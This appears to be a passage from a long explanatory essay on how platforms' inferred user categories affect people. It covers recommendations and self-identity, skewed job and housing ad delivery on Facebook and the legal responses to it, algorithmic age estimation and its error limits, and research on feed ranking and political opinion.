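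The audit is good evidence that watch time strongly affects a new account's feed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single search. Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search leaves a lasting trace, but every account had made a search, so the audit could not measure how many mental health videos TikTok would have recommended without one. The software that labelled the videos also made a fair number of mistakes, particularly about which were harmful or supportive, though these should matter less for comparisons between groups of accounts.

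The audit can't show anything about identity, because it used accounts and no person took part. "Self-diagnosis" was one of the two largest kinds of potentially harmful content. A teenager who watched such videos might wrongly conclude that she has a disorder, but she might also dismiss them, or recognise a condition that she really has and see a doctor.

For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held design workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. The participants had folk theories, or informal beliefs about how their feeds worked, but could not clearly connect what they did with what they then saw and how it made them feel. Someone in that position can't easily tell whether a run of videos about depression reflects anything about them. The videos may have appeared because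 they paused on a similar one last week, or because the app was trying something new.

### Can a recommender help people know themselves?

The philosopher Étienne Brown thinks that being classified can change how people see themselves (*Recommended Selves*, 2026). Brown starts from the observation that people learn about themselves from others as well as by introspection. For example, a mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Recommendations can prompt similar questions. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown adds that a platform's records differ from what people choose to tell their friends, so its recommendations may draw attention to something that friends have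 missed.

Casey Doyle has argued against "listening to algorithms" to learn about ourselves. Such systems predict what one person will do from what similar people have done, much as actuaries do. Doyle thinks that each of us has to make up our own mind about what we believe and want, and that someone who defers to a prediction is no longer doing this. It would be strange for someone to say "I'm angry" only because a wristband had detected anger in their voice.

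Brown replies that House did not defer to the recommendations. They led her to ask whether she might be bisexual, and she answered the question herself. Brown also defends a modest use of actuarial reasoning. Someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how similar people have found parenthood, as long as the answer is only part of the evidence. This seems right, and Doyle's argument applies only to pure deference. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, since a person who sees the same suggestion every day for months may stop treating it as a question.

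Brown is more concerned that people can't see why they got a recommendation. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family to correct this. The system had used her location, because she lives in Whitechapel, where many Muslims live.

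What a viewer can learn about herself from a recommendation depends on why she received it. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 viewers are bisexual, and that it recommends lesbian dramas to 60 per cent of them and 20 per cent of everyone else. Then 60 bisexual viewers and 180 others get the recommendation, so a quarter of recipients are bisexual, compared with a tenth of all viewers. A viewer who knew this would have some reason to wonder whether she was bisexual, but three recipients in four would not be. If the service instead chose by neighbourhood and reached both groups at the same rate, the proportion would stay at a tenth and the recommendation would give her no evidence either way, though it would look the same on her screen.

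Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what "users like you" means, including whether the likeness is in behaviour or location. This would have helped Farah. Brown admits that engineers can't yet clearly explain the most complex systems. He also sees a problem with giving users more control, because House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. He suggests that a platform could tell users which groups' tastes they seem to share and ask whether they want more of the same. That would be an explicit label, and if Summers and colleagues are right, the label itself could change how a person answers.

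### Who is missing from the studies

House's story also shows a problem with the interviews. In the numerical example, 180 viewers who are not bisexual got the same dramas as the 60 who are. A researcher who recruits LGBTQ+ adults may meet some of the 60 but will meet none of the 180. Most of the 180 probably watched something else. A few may have wondered about themselves for an uneasy month before deciding the suggestion was wrong, and they have little reason to write an article about it. Both interview studies of sexuality recruited only LGBTQ+ people, so neither could show how often a feed misleads someone or has no effect.

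The experiments avoid this problem by assigning labels at random, but they have mostly tested mild traits such as being sophisticated or outdoorsy. A shift of 0.8 on a seven-point scale of sophistication is much less than a change in someone's sexual identity. Taken together, the two literatures don't show that feeds can do in months to sexuality what an advertisement did in minutes to people's opinion of their own taste. A more cautious reading that fits both is that a label can strengthen or bring forward a view of oneself that was already available.

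The effects could be larger outside the laboratory, mainly because of repetition. Petro suggests that people who constantly see messages implying they are unfit may come to think of themselves that way more readily, even when they see an ordinary fitness advertisement. She thinks this might lead them to exercise or make them feel worse about their bodies. But people may get used to such messages and stop noticing them, as they do with most advertising. None of these experiments followed people long enough to find out which happens.

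## What can a category open or close to a person?

A category can affect people without changing how they see themselves. If Facebook's software predicts that Ines is unlikely to click on a job advertisement, it may show the advertisement to other people instead, and she may never learn that the job existed. If a video app's software estimates from her viewing that she is 16, the app may stop working for her at midnight, although she is an adult. Researchers have repeatedly tested how platforms choose who sees advertisements by buying some and recording who saw them. Age estimates are harder to test from outside, and many published figures are limits that companies have promised to meet.

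### How an auction skews an audience

An advertiser on Facebook sets a budget and chooses an audience, which can be as broad as every adult in the United States. Facebook then decides which of those people see the advertisement. Whenever there is space for one on somebody's screen, Facebook holds an auction among all the advertisements whose audience includes that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. Meta ranks the entries by what it calls total value, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write as

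$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. Meta's software usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a timber company advertises lumberjack jobs to all adults and bids $1 per click. Facebook predicts a 2 per cent chance that Omar will click and a 1.5 per cent chance that Ines will. Leaving the advertisement's quality aside, showing it is worth 2 cents for Omar and 1.5 cents for Ines. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.8 cents for each of them, Omar sees the job advertisement and Ines sees the rival one.

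The company did not ask for men, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. If the same figures held for men and women generally, three women would click for every four men, but the auction would show the job only to men. In practice the rivals' values vary between auctions, so some women would see it, but the audience could still be much more lopsided than the difference in interest.

Prices can skew an audience too. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a small budget will mostly reach men, whatever the advertisement is about. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker suggested this explanation after their advertisement about science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on it.

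### The 2019 experiments

When the US housing department accused Facebook's delivery system of discriminating, the company answered that the department had "no evidence". Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, changing only one feature in each experiment to see how the audience changed.

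They first varied the budget. The same advertisement, aimed at the same people, reached an audience that was more than 55 per cent men on the lowest daily budgets and less than 45 per cent men on the highest. This fits the price explanation.

Next, the researchers kept the budget fixed and varied the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 per cent men on average, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 per cent women, although both could be shown to any American adult in the researchers' uploaded lists. Most of the gap came from the picture. When the advertisements contained only a link, the audience was 48 per cent men for a bodybuilding site and 40 per cent men for a fashion site. Adding a headline and text hardly changed these figures, but adding the picture brought back the large gap.

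Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures in advertisements or only responding to which ones men and women clicked on. They made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the original image was still in the file. When the researchers aimed these advertisements at all US users, the audience was about 60 per cent men for pictures chosen to appeal to men, and about 45 per cent men for pictures chosen to appeal to women. Nobody could have reacted to what the pictures showed, so the software must have classified the files and predicted who would be interested.

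Such predictions are presumably based on how people responded to earlier advertisements, so they could be self-confirming, as in the theory of performative prediction. If Facebook rarely shows women advertisements for lumber jobs, few women will click on them, and the data used to retrain the model will contain little evidence that some women would apply.

Facebook tells advertisers the gender and location of the people their ads reached but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to upload lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They couldn't assign a race to about a tenth of the deliveries, which went to people outside these areas.

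They then advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with five different pictures for each kind, and targeted the same people with all the advertisements. The audience for the lumber advertisements was 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white. The audience was 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs, 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs, and over 65 per cent women and over 75 per cent Black for janitor jobs. Rivals' bids can't explain these differences, since all the job advertisements faced the same competition. In a similar test of housing advertisements, the share of Black viewers ranged from 51 per cent to over 72 per cent.

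Ali and colleagues accept that showing people relevant advertisements is sometimes supposed to produce a skewed audience. Their advertisement for a list of hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13 per cent white, while one for country music reached an audience that was 80 per cent white, and few would object if the listeners' tastes really differ that much. Someone could say the same about advertisements for lumberjack jobs, since most lumberjacks are men. In a 2021 audit, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tried to rule out that explanation by comparing advertisements for pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. They found skew by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, so qualifications can't account for all of the skew on Facebook.

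Ali and colleagues ran their own advertisements and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. They write that they can't say how Facebook delivers job advertisements in general. They also didn't track which viewers applied or were hired. A woman who doesn't see a lumber job on Facebook may find it on a jobs site, and it is still unknown how often people lose an opportunity altogether.

### The housing settlement

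In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode, as part of a settlement of several lawsuits. The agreement restricted what advertisers could choose, but not how Facebook selected which users in the target audience saw an advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over this delivery process as well, alleging that the algorithms behind its housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled at once. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, stopped offering housing advertisers a tool related to lookalike audiences, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

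"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is the gap between the people who could have seen an advertisement and the people who did:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} \lvert e_g - d_g \rvert$$

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the times Meta showed the advertisement. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60 per cent of the showings go to men, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.10, or 10 per cent. Meta would have to move 100 of every 1,000 showings from men to women to match the eligible audience.

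The eligible shares also depend on how much people use Meta's apps, because Meta calculates them from all the advertisements that the eligible people saw in the previous 30 days. If women make up half of those people but saw 60 per cent of the advertisements, the target is 60 per cent women.

While a housing advertisement is running, the system measures its variance from time to time, and a model raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. According to Imana and colleagues, the model receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race. It has learned which change in the bid is likely to reduce the variance.

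To measure the variance, Meta uses the gender that users report but estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It therefore uses one inferred category to correct the effects of others. If the estimates are wrong for many people, the measured variance will be wrong too.

The settlement set the minimum share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10 or 5 per cent over each four-month period, so not every advertisement had to meet these limits.

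| Variance no higher than | Shown at least 300 times | Shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by gender | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5% by gender | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy, checks compliance. Meta proposed it and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variances from figures that Meta supplies, but it runs no test advertisements and can't see Meta's internal data, so it would struggle to detect a mistake in those figures.

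### What the system did in a test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside and published the results in June 2025. They could not run real housing advertisements without the system, since Meta requires advertisers to declare them. Instead, they ran pairs of identical advertisements for other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities, and declared one copy in each pair as housing to switch the system on. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a different but similarly balanced list of North Carolina voters. They ran 36 pairs, half to test race and half to test gender.

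The system reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests without the system, but fell below 10 per cent in all 18 when it was used, and below 5 per cent in 15. The gender tests were less informative, because 15 of the 18 were already below 5 per cent without it.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on. Those audiences were likely to look close to the estimated target because it was their own average. But the advertisements were for very different products, and all their audiences were within ten percentage points of the same racial mix, which would be hard to explain if the system had no effect.

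With the correction system on, an advertisement reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02 per cent. Meta passed this cost on to advertisers without telling them, as it does not report the system's changes to their bids.

A fall in viewers can be a sign of levelling down, in which a system makes groups more equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. Six of the pairs were for the hair product, which tends to reach Black women when the system isn't used. The system cut the number of Black people and women who saw it, as intended, but in four of the six pairs fewer white people or men saw it too. Missing an advertisement for a hair product does little harm, but if the same happened with advertisements for flats, the group that had been missing out would hear of even fewer flats.

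The settlement counts showings rather than people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, Meta shows an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the target is half men and half women, the variance is zero, so the settlement would not penalise this.

They also point out that a small advertisement counts as much towards the targets as a huge one. The race target allows 19 per cent of advertisements to miss the 10 per cent limit. As they had no figures for housing, they looked at about 33,000 political advertisements, which had been shown 1.3 billion times in total. If Meta exempted the largest 19 per cent of these, it would exempt 78.9 per cent of the showings. The terms permit Meta to exempt the largest advertisements, but there is no evidence that it has done so.

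Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets, but the effect seemed weaker. The hair advertisement's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 43 to 44 per cent when the researchers declared it as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent when they declared it as a job or credit advertisement. They made this comparison with only one product, three times in each category, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results suggest that Meta corrected its system most where a court was checking.

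Equal treatment can cost less than this. Imana and colleagues also divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of these tests, each group saw more of the advertisement than under Meta's system, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it, so Meta could divide the budget for them.

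When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would last through 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced an extension or replacement. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last of which it revised in December 2024. Meta may well have kept the system running, and the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company. But unless somebody extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or let a reviewer check whether it does.

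### Rulings on job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

The American settlement does not protect people in Europe, where equality bodies have considered the same problem in job advertisements. Their evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign group that bought Facebook advertisements linking to real vacancies. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in the country concerned, without specifying men or women. Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teacher jobs mostly to women.

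In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought the complaint. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent the discrimination.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. It found that Meta's system discriminated indirectly, meaning that it appeared neutral but put one sex at a disadvantage. It recommended that Meta correct the system and gave the company three months to report the steps it had taken.

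Neither decision is legally binding. The Dutch institute can't impose a fine, and the French authority can recommend changes but not order them. A claimant could still cite either decision in court. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options. It had earlier replied to Global Witness's findings by saying that it restricts how advertisers can target job advertisements. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, since Global Witness had not targeted either sex.

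The evidence is simpler than in the American audits. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different training, and more men than women may be looking for work as mechanics. The tests therefore show that Facebook's delivery of job ads followed the existing division of labour, but not how far it went beyond that division. The equality bodies could find discrimination without knowing this, because they were asking whether Meta's system treated men and women differently without good reason.

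### Is an advertisement a service?

These cases assume that people lose something when a platform doesn't show them an advertisement. An American lawsuit, Liapes v. Facebook, has tested that assumption. Samantha Liapes, a woman in her late forties, wanted life insurance and said that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law that entitles everyone to full and equal services from businesses. A trial court dismissed the case, but in September 2023 a California appeals court revived it, ruling only that her claims, if true, could amount to discrimination.

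The main argument against the decision is that an advertisement is speech, not a service. Liapes had the same kind of Facebook account as everyone else, and no insurer had refused her a policy. She had missed some insurance advertisements that she could have looked for herself. A magazine for retired people carries different advertisements from a magazine for students, and nobody thinks it denies students a service. If every advertisement had to reach men and women, or young and old, equally, much harmless marketing might become illegal, and courts would be telling publishers what to print.

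The comparison with magazines is weaker than it looks, because anyone can pick up a magazine for retired people and see its advertisements, but a Facebook user can't open another person's feed. Meta keeps a searchable library of advertisements, but people have to know what to look for. American law also treats some advertisements as more than speech, since it forbids landlords and employers from advertising in ways that exclude protected groups. The objection seems persuasive for hair products, much less so for housing, and somewhere in between for insurance.

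Meta also invoked Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what others publish on them. The appeals court rejected this defence because Liapes was complaining about Facebook's own tools and algorithm. Ali and colleagues had expected their findings to matter to such a defence. An advertiser who writes a neutral advertisement and chooses a neutral audience hasn't caused the skew, so it is harder for the platform to present itself as a neutral publisher of the advertiser's choices.

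TikTok has made a related argument about ordinary videos. California forbids platforms from showing minors a personalised feed unless a parent agrees, and TikTok claims that its feed is its own editorial speech. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge refused to block the law in August 2026 and that TikTok has appealed. From January 2027, apps will also have to check whether their Californian users are adults, so a platform will need to classify people as adults or minors before it may sort them into any other categories.

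### How software estimates age

People can't complain about a job advertisement they never saw, but someone a platform takes for a minor usually notices because some feature stops working.

Platforms used to rely on the birth date a user typed in, which children could easily falsify. Now their software also estimates age from what people do. Fortune (2026) gives the example of someone who is always offline during school hours, who is probably a student but could also be a teacher. Meta combines such patterns with the text people write and visual cues in their photographs, such as height and bone structure. TikTok scans profiles, captions, subtitles and direct messages for signs that a user is under 13, and two levels of human reviewers then check the accounts it flags. TikTok says it bans tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts, but PPC Land notes that it does not report how many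 of the bans are correct or how many teenagers it wrongly identifies as under 13.

Alabama's consent decree with TikTok, which a judge signed in September 2026, also requires the company to build a prototype by March 2027 that looks for children among the friends of accounts it has already deleted (Rijo, 2026, *Alabama caps TikTok teens at two hours a day*). The software will examine posts and comments for clues to a person's age. If it finds none, it will presume that the person is under 13. An adult who posts nothing could therefore be taken for a child because TikTok deleted a younger cousin's account.

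OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and any age they have stated. If the model predicts that someone is under 18, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm.

TikTok's Alabama decree covers anyone with a "predicted or stated age of 13 to 17", so the software's estimate is enough to trigger its restrictions. TikTok must by default limit these users to two hours a day, not counting search, messages or videos of at least ten minutes. It must block most of the app from midnight to 6 a.m., silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. By June 2027 it must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't based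 on their behaviour, such as a chronological one. Being classified as a teenager therefore gives users the right to avoid many other inferred categories. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok agrees to teen usage restrictions in Alabama*, describes the terms as very similar to those Meta had accepted shortly before.

### Limits on one kind of error

The Alabama decree limits how often TikTok's age estimates may be wrong. By September 2027 the false positive rate must be no higher than 14 per cent for users aged 16 and 17 and 7 per cent for those aged 13 to 15. A year later the limits fall to 10 and 5 per cent.

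Meta's own methods must meet the same figures under its August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general. The settlement defines a false positive as a user aged 13 to 17 whom Meta takes for an adult, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. The definition leaves out users who deliberately get around the check. If Alabama's decree uses the term in the same way, TikTok may treat up to 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 as adults in the first year.

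These limits don't cover adults whom the software takes for teenagers, and a strict limit on one error encourages the other. A program that classified everybody as 15 would have a false positive rate of zero, though no platform would do that because it would lose many of its adult users.

Suppose the software scores how likely each user is to be an adult, and 20 per cent of 17-year-olds and 70 per cent of 19-year-olds score above 60. A platform that treats everyone above 60 as an adult will let through 20 per cent of the 17-year-olds and wrongly restrict 30 per cent of the 19-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 75 might let through only 10 per cent of the 17-year-olds but restrict half the 19-year-olds. Because platforms have far more adult users than teenage ones, even a low error rate among adults can affect a lot of people.

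An age-checking method that Meta buys from another company has to meet a limit of 3 per cent for ages 13 to 15, stricter than the 5 per cent that Meta's own methods must eventually reach. New York has set five limits, from 0.1 per cent for children of 7 and under to 15 per cent for 17-year-olds, in a rule that takes effect in January 2027. The rule leaves inconclusive results out of one accuracy measure and includes them in another, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Meta's.

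Nobody will know for some time whether the platforms meet these limits. An accredited outside body must test Meta's methods every year, and an independent auditor will review how the company carries out the settlement. In Alabama, TikTok will certify its own compliance based on internal tests, but an independent auditor will take over if at least 40 attorneys general sign equivalent agreements.

### Appeals and identity checks

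An adult whom the software classifies as a minor can usually appeal, but normally has to provide more personal information. ChatGPT users can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that checks identities. Other services may ask for a government document.

Documents collected for appeals can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers had breached a supplier's system and might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier used the photographs to review appeals about age. These users had given up some of their privacy to challenge a decision they believed was wrong.

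Supporters of inferring age from behaviour reply that the alternative is worse, because if the law requires platforms to treat minors differently and software can't estimate age, every user has to prove their age. Suppose an app has 1,000 users and its software can confidently classify 900 of them from their behaviour. Only the remaining 100 need to show a document or a selfie, and the other 900 notice nothing. The platform already recorded most of that behaviour to choose videos and advertisements, so it may need to collect little extra data.

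This is a good argument against checking everybody's documents, but a weaker defence of privacy in general. The software has to analyse all 1,000 users, including the adults, and in TikTok's case the analysis can include their private messages. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the settlement will require Meta to collect more personal information from users of all ages. The settlement does make Meta delete the material it gathers for age checks soon after establishing someone's age, except for some data on children under 13 and some technical records.

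Meta may keep the label "teen" or "adult" after it has deleted the evidence behind it, because the deletion rule does not cover the label. Deleting the evidence protects people from leaks, but someone who disputes the label months later may find nothing left to check it against and have to supply new evidence.

Some people are more likely than others to be among the 100 who have to identify themselves. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposes broad age-verification laws, explains that age estimates come as ranges. A platform that needs to know whether someone is 18 can't use a range of 15 to 19, so people close to that age are more likely to have to show a document. Software that estimates age from faces also makes more mistakes about trans and non-binary people, people of colour and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. Some of them have no suitable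 document, and parents may keep the passports of teenagers who want to prove that they are 16 and not 12.

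## Do inferred categories change who sees politics, and what they think?

If an app classifies Ines as uninterested in politics, her feed shows more posts about bread and fewer about the local election. Unlike an adult misclassified as a teenager, she may not notice, because she can't see the posts she missed.

Worries about inferred categories often combine separate claims about exposure, opinion and persuasion. The exposure claim is that a category such as "interested in politics" changes how much politics a person sees. The opinion claim is that seeing different posts changes what people think. The persuasion claim is that a campaign persuades more people if it chooses its message by inferred type. Any of these could be true without the others. Ines might see half as much politics as Omar and vote as she would have anyway, and a campaign might persuade her with an advertisement it showed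 to everyone.

### Interest categories and the feed

In *Algorithmic inference, political interest, and exposure to news and politics on Facebook*, Thorson, Cotter and colleagues (2021) combined people's survey answers with the interests Facebook had listed in their accounts. People whom Facebook had classified as interested in news or politics were more likely to get such content in their feeds, even after accounting for how interested they said they were.

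In a 2018 presentation of the project, team members reported that 52 per cent of participants had no political interests on their lists and another 26 per cent had only one or two. Pew likewise found that about half of American Facebook users had no political label. The presenters suggested that feedback might widen the gap between users with few or no listed political interests and those with many, since political advertisers choose their audiences by these interests and each click on an advertisement strengthens the interest used to target it.

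The study can't prove that the category caused the exposure, because a survey answer is a crude measure of interest. Suppose 200 people all say they are "somewhat interested" in politics, but 100 of them often click on political posts and 100 rarely do. Facebook gives the label to 80 of the frequent clickers and 20 of the others. Suppose the label has no effect, and politics makes up 20 per cent of each frequent clicker's feed and 10 per cent of everyone else's because of who their friends are. Politics then makes up an average of (80 × 20 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 18 per cent of the feeds of people with the label, and 12 per cent for those without it. The label would predict exposure even among people who reported the same interest.

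The influence could also run the other way. Someone whose friends post constantly about elections will see more politics, click on some of it and be put in the category as a result. To find out what the category does, Facebook would have to add or remove it at random on some accounts and compare the feeds.

### How much politics is there to see?

People also differ in how much politics is available to them before a platform ranks any posts. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They sampled a tenth of these and used a language model to classify the posts from 2012 to 2023. After weighting the sample to resemble the population, they estimated that about 18 per cent of what people could have seen from these sources was political. The figure was 12 per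 cent for people aged 18 to 24 and 25 per cent for those aged 65 or over. It was about 14 per cent for Hispanic users and 20 per cent for white and Asian users, and it was higher for men than for women.

Facebook's ranking did not affect these figures, though its recommendations may have influenced which pages people followed. A young woman who follows few political pages would see less politics even if Facebook had inferred nothing about her. The gaps are therefore not evidence that inferred categories keep politics from young people. The figures also leave out recommendations and friends' posts. Followed sources supplied only 30 to 40 per cent of what people saw in their feeds in 2021 and 2022.

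People can also see politics without following political pages. Of the political posts, 16 per cent came from pages about politics, while 31 per cent came from pages about something else. If Facebook classified Carl as interested in football but not politics, he could still see an argument about immigration in a football group.

Zaman and colleagues also say that a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking raised the political share of people's feeds by 15.5 per cent in its first year, mainly by filtering out non-political posts. Their data don't quite support this, because the data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed people. Pages may have published fewer non-political posts after the change.

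A platform can also reduce how much politics everyone sees. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examines 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to them fell by about 78 per cent from 2021 to 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by the same percentage. Reactions are only a proxy for views. But the news organisations didn't post less, and visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable, so Facebook's decision to prioritise news less is the most plausible cause. Reactions to news rose again after Meta reversed the policy in January 2025.

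Someone whom Facebook had classified as interested in news could well have seen less of it in 2024 than in 2021, even if the category stayed the same. A category's effect depends on how the platform treats news at the time, and the findings by Thorson and colleagues predate Facebook's cut to news.

### The filter bubble

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. The argument is that a platform learns which views a person likes, shows more of them and leaves out the rest. The person can't see what is missing and may conclude that most people agree with them. Political scientists worry most about the version in which people also become more extreme or more hostile to the other side. Filter bubbles are created by software, whereas people can build echo chambers for themselves by choosing like-minded friends.

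An early study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy and colleagues, 2015), followed news through the feeds of 10.1 million American users. It compared what users' friends shared, what the ranked feed displayed and what users clicked on. Users' own choices did more than the ranking to limit their exposure to news from the opposing political side. The researchers worked at Facebook, which gave them data no outsider had but also gives readers reason to want an independent check. The ranking also depends partly on what people clicked on before, so its effect is hard to separate from that of their choices.

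Meta later worked with academics on a set of studies during the 2020 US election. Andy Guess, a political scientist who took part, described several of them in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* The median Facebook user got just over half of their feed from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that Meta's software predicted to share the user's politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from such sources. But political news and information made up less than 7 per cent of what people saw. Posts from a like-minded source counted as like-minded content even when they weren't political, such as a cousin's wedding photographs.

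The ranking seems to have contributed to this, since people who switched to a chronological feed saw a smaller share of posts from like-minded sources. Another paper from the collaboration concluded that ranking also increased ideological segregation in news. A letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), disputed this, arguing that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall in the sample.

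### The 2020 election experiments

The collaboration also tested whether changing people's feeds would change their opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no significant effect on any of the eight outcomes they measured, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

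A second experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). These people saw less political news and became worse at identifying recent events, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A third experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers again found almost no effect on attitudes.

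These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of a more balanced feed would make Americans less polarised. They are weaker evidence about what the feeds had done in the years before. Guess told Grossmann that some participants had been on Facebook for more than a decade, and that social media supplies only part of what people learn about politics. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds that recommendations may already have shaped whom participants followed, which a temporary change to the feed doesn't undo. A chronological feed also still contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

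After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which also complicated the comparison with the chronological feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, whose members still had the ranked feed. The experiment may therefore have made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was, although this affects the findings about misinformation more directly than those about attitudes.

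### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Twitter had run a much larger experiment of its own, keeping nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that in six of the seven countries studied, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The study measured what people could see in their feeds but did not test whether it changed their opinions.

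Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied opinions in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the chronological one or the ranked "For you" one. Users could choose between the two in their settings, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. About a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on, whereas the Meta studies had only switched it off.

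The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

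All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, while none of those of switching off were. When Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The estimate for switching off was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

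The researchers think the accounts people followed explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Other users who switched the algorithm off still followed the accounts they had found through it. This could also explain the null results at Meta. But the participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and people who opt for a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than other users do. Reweighting the groups by age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, though the groups could still differ in ways nobody measured.

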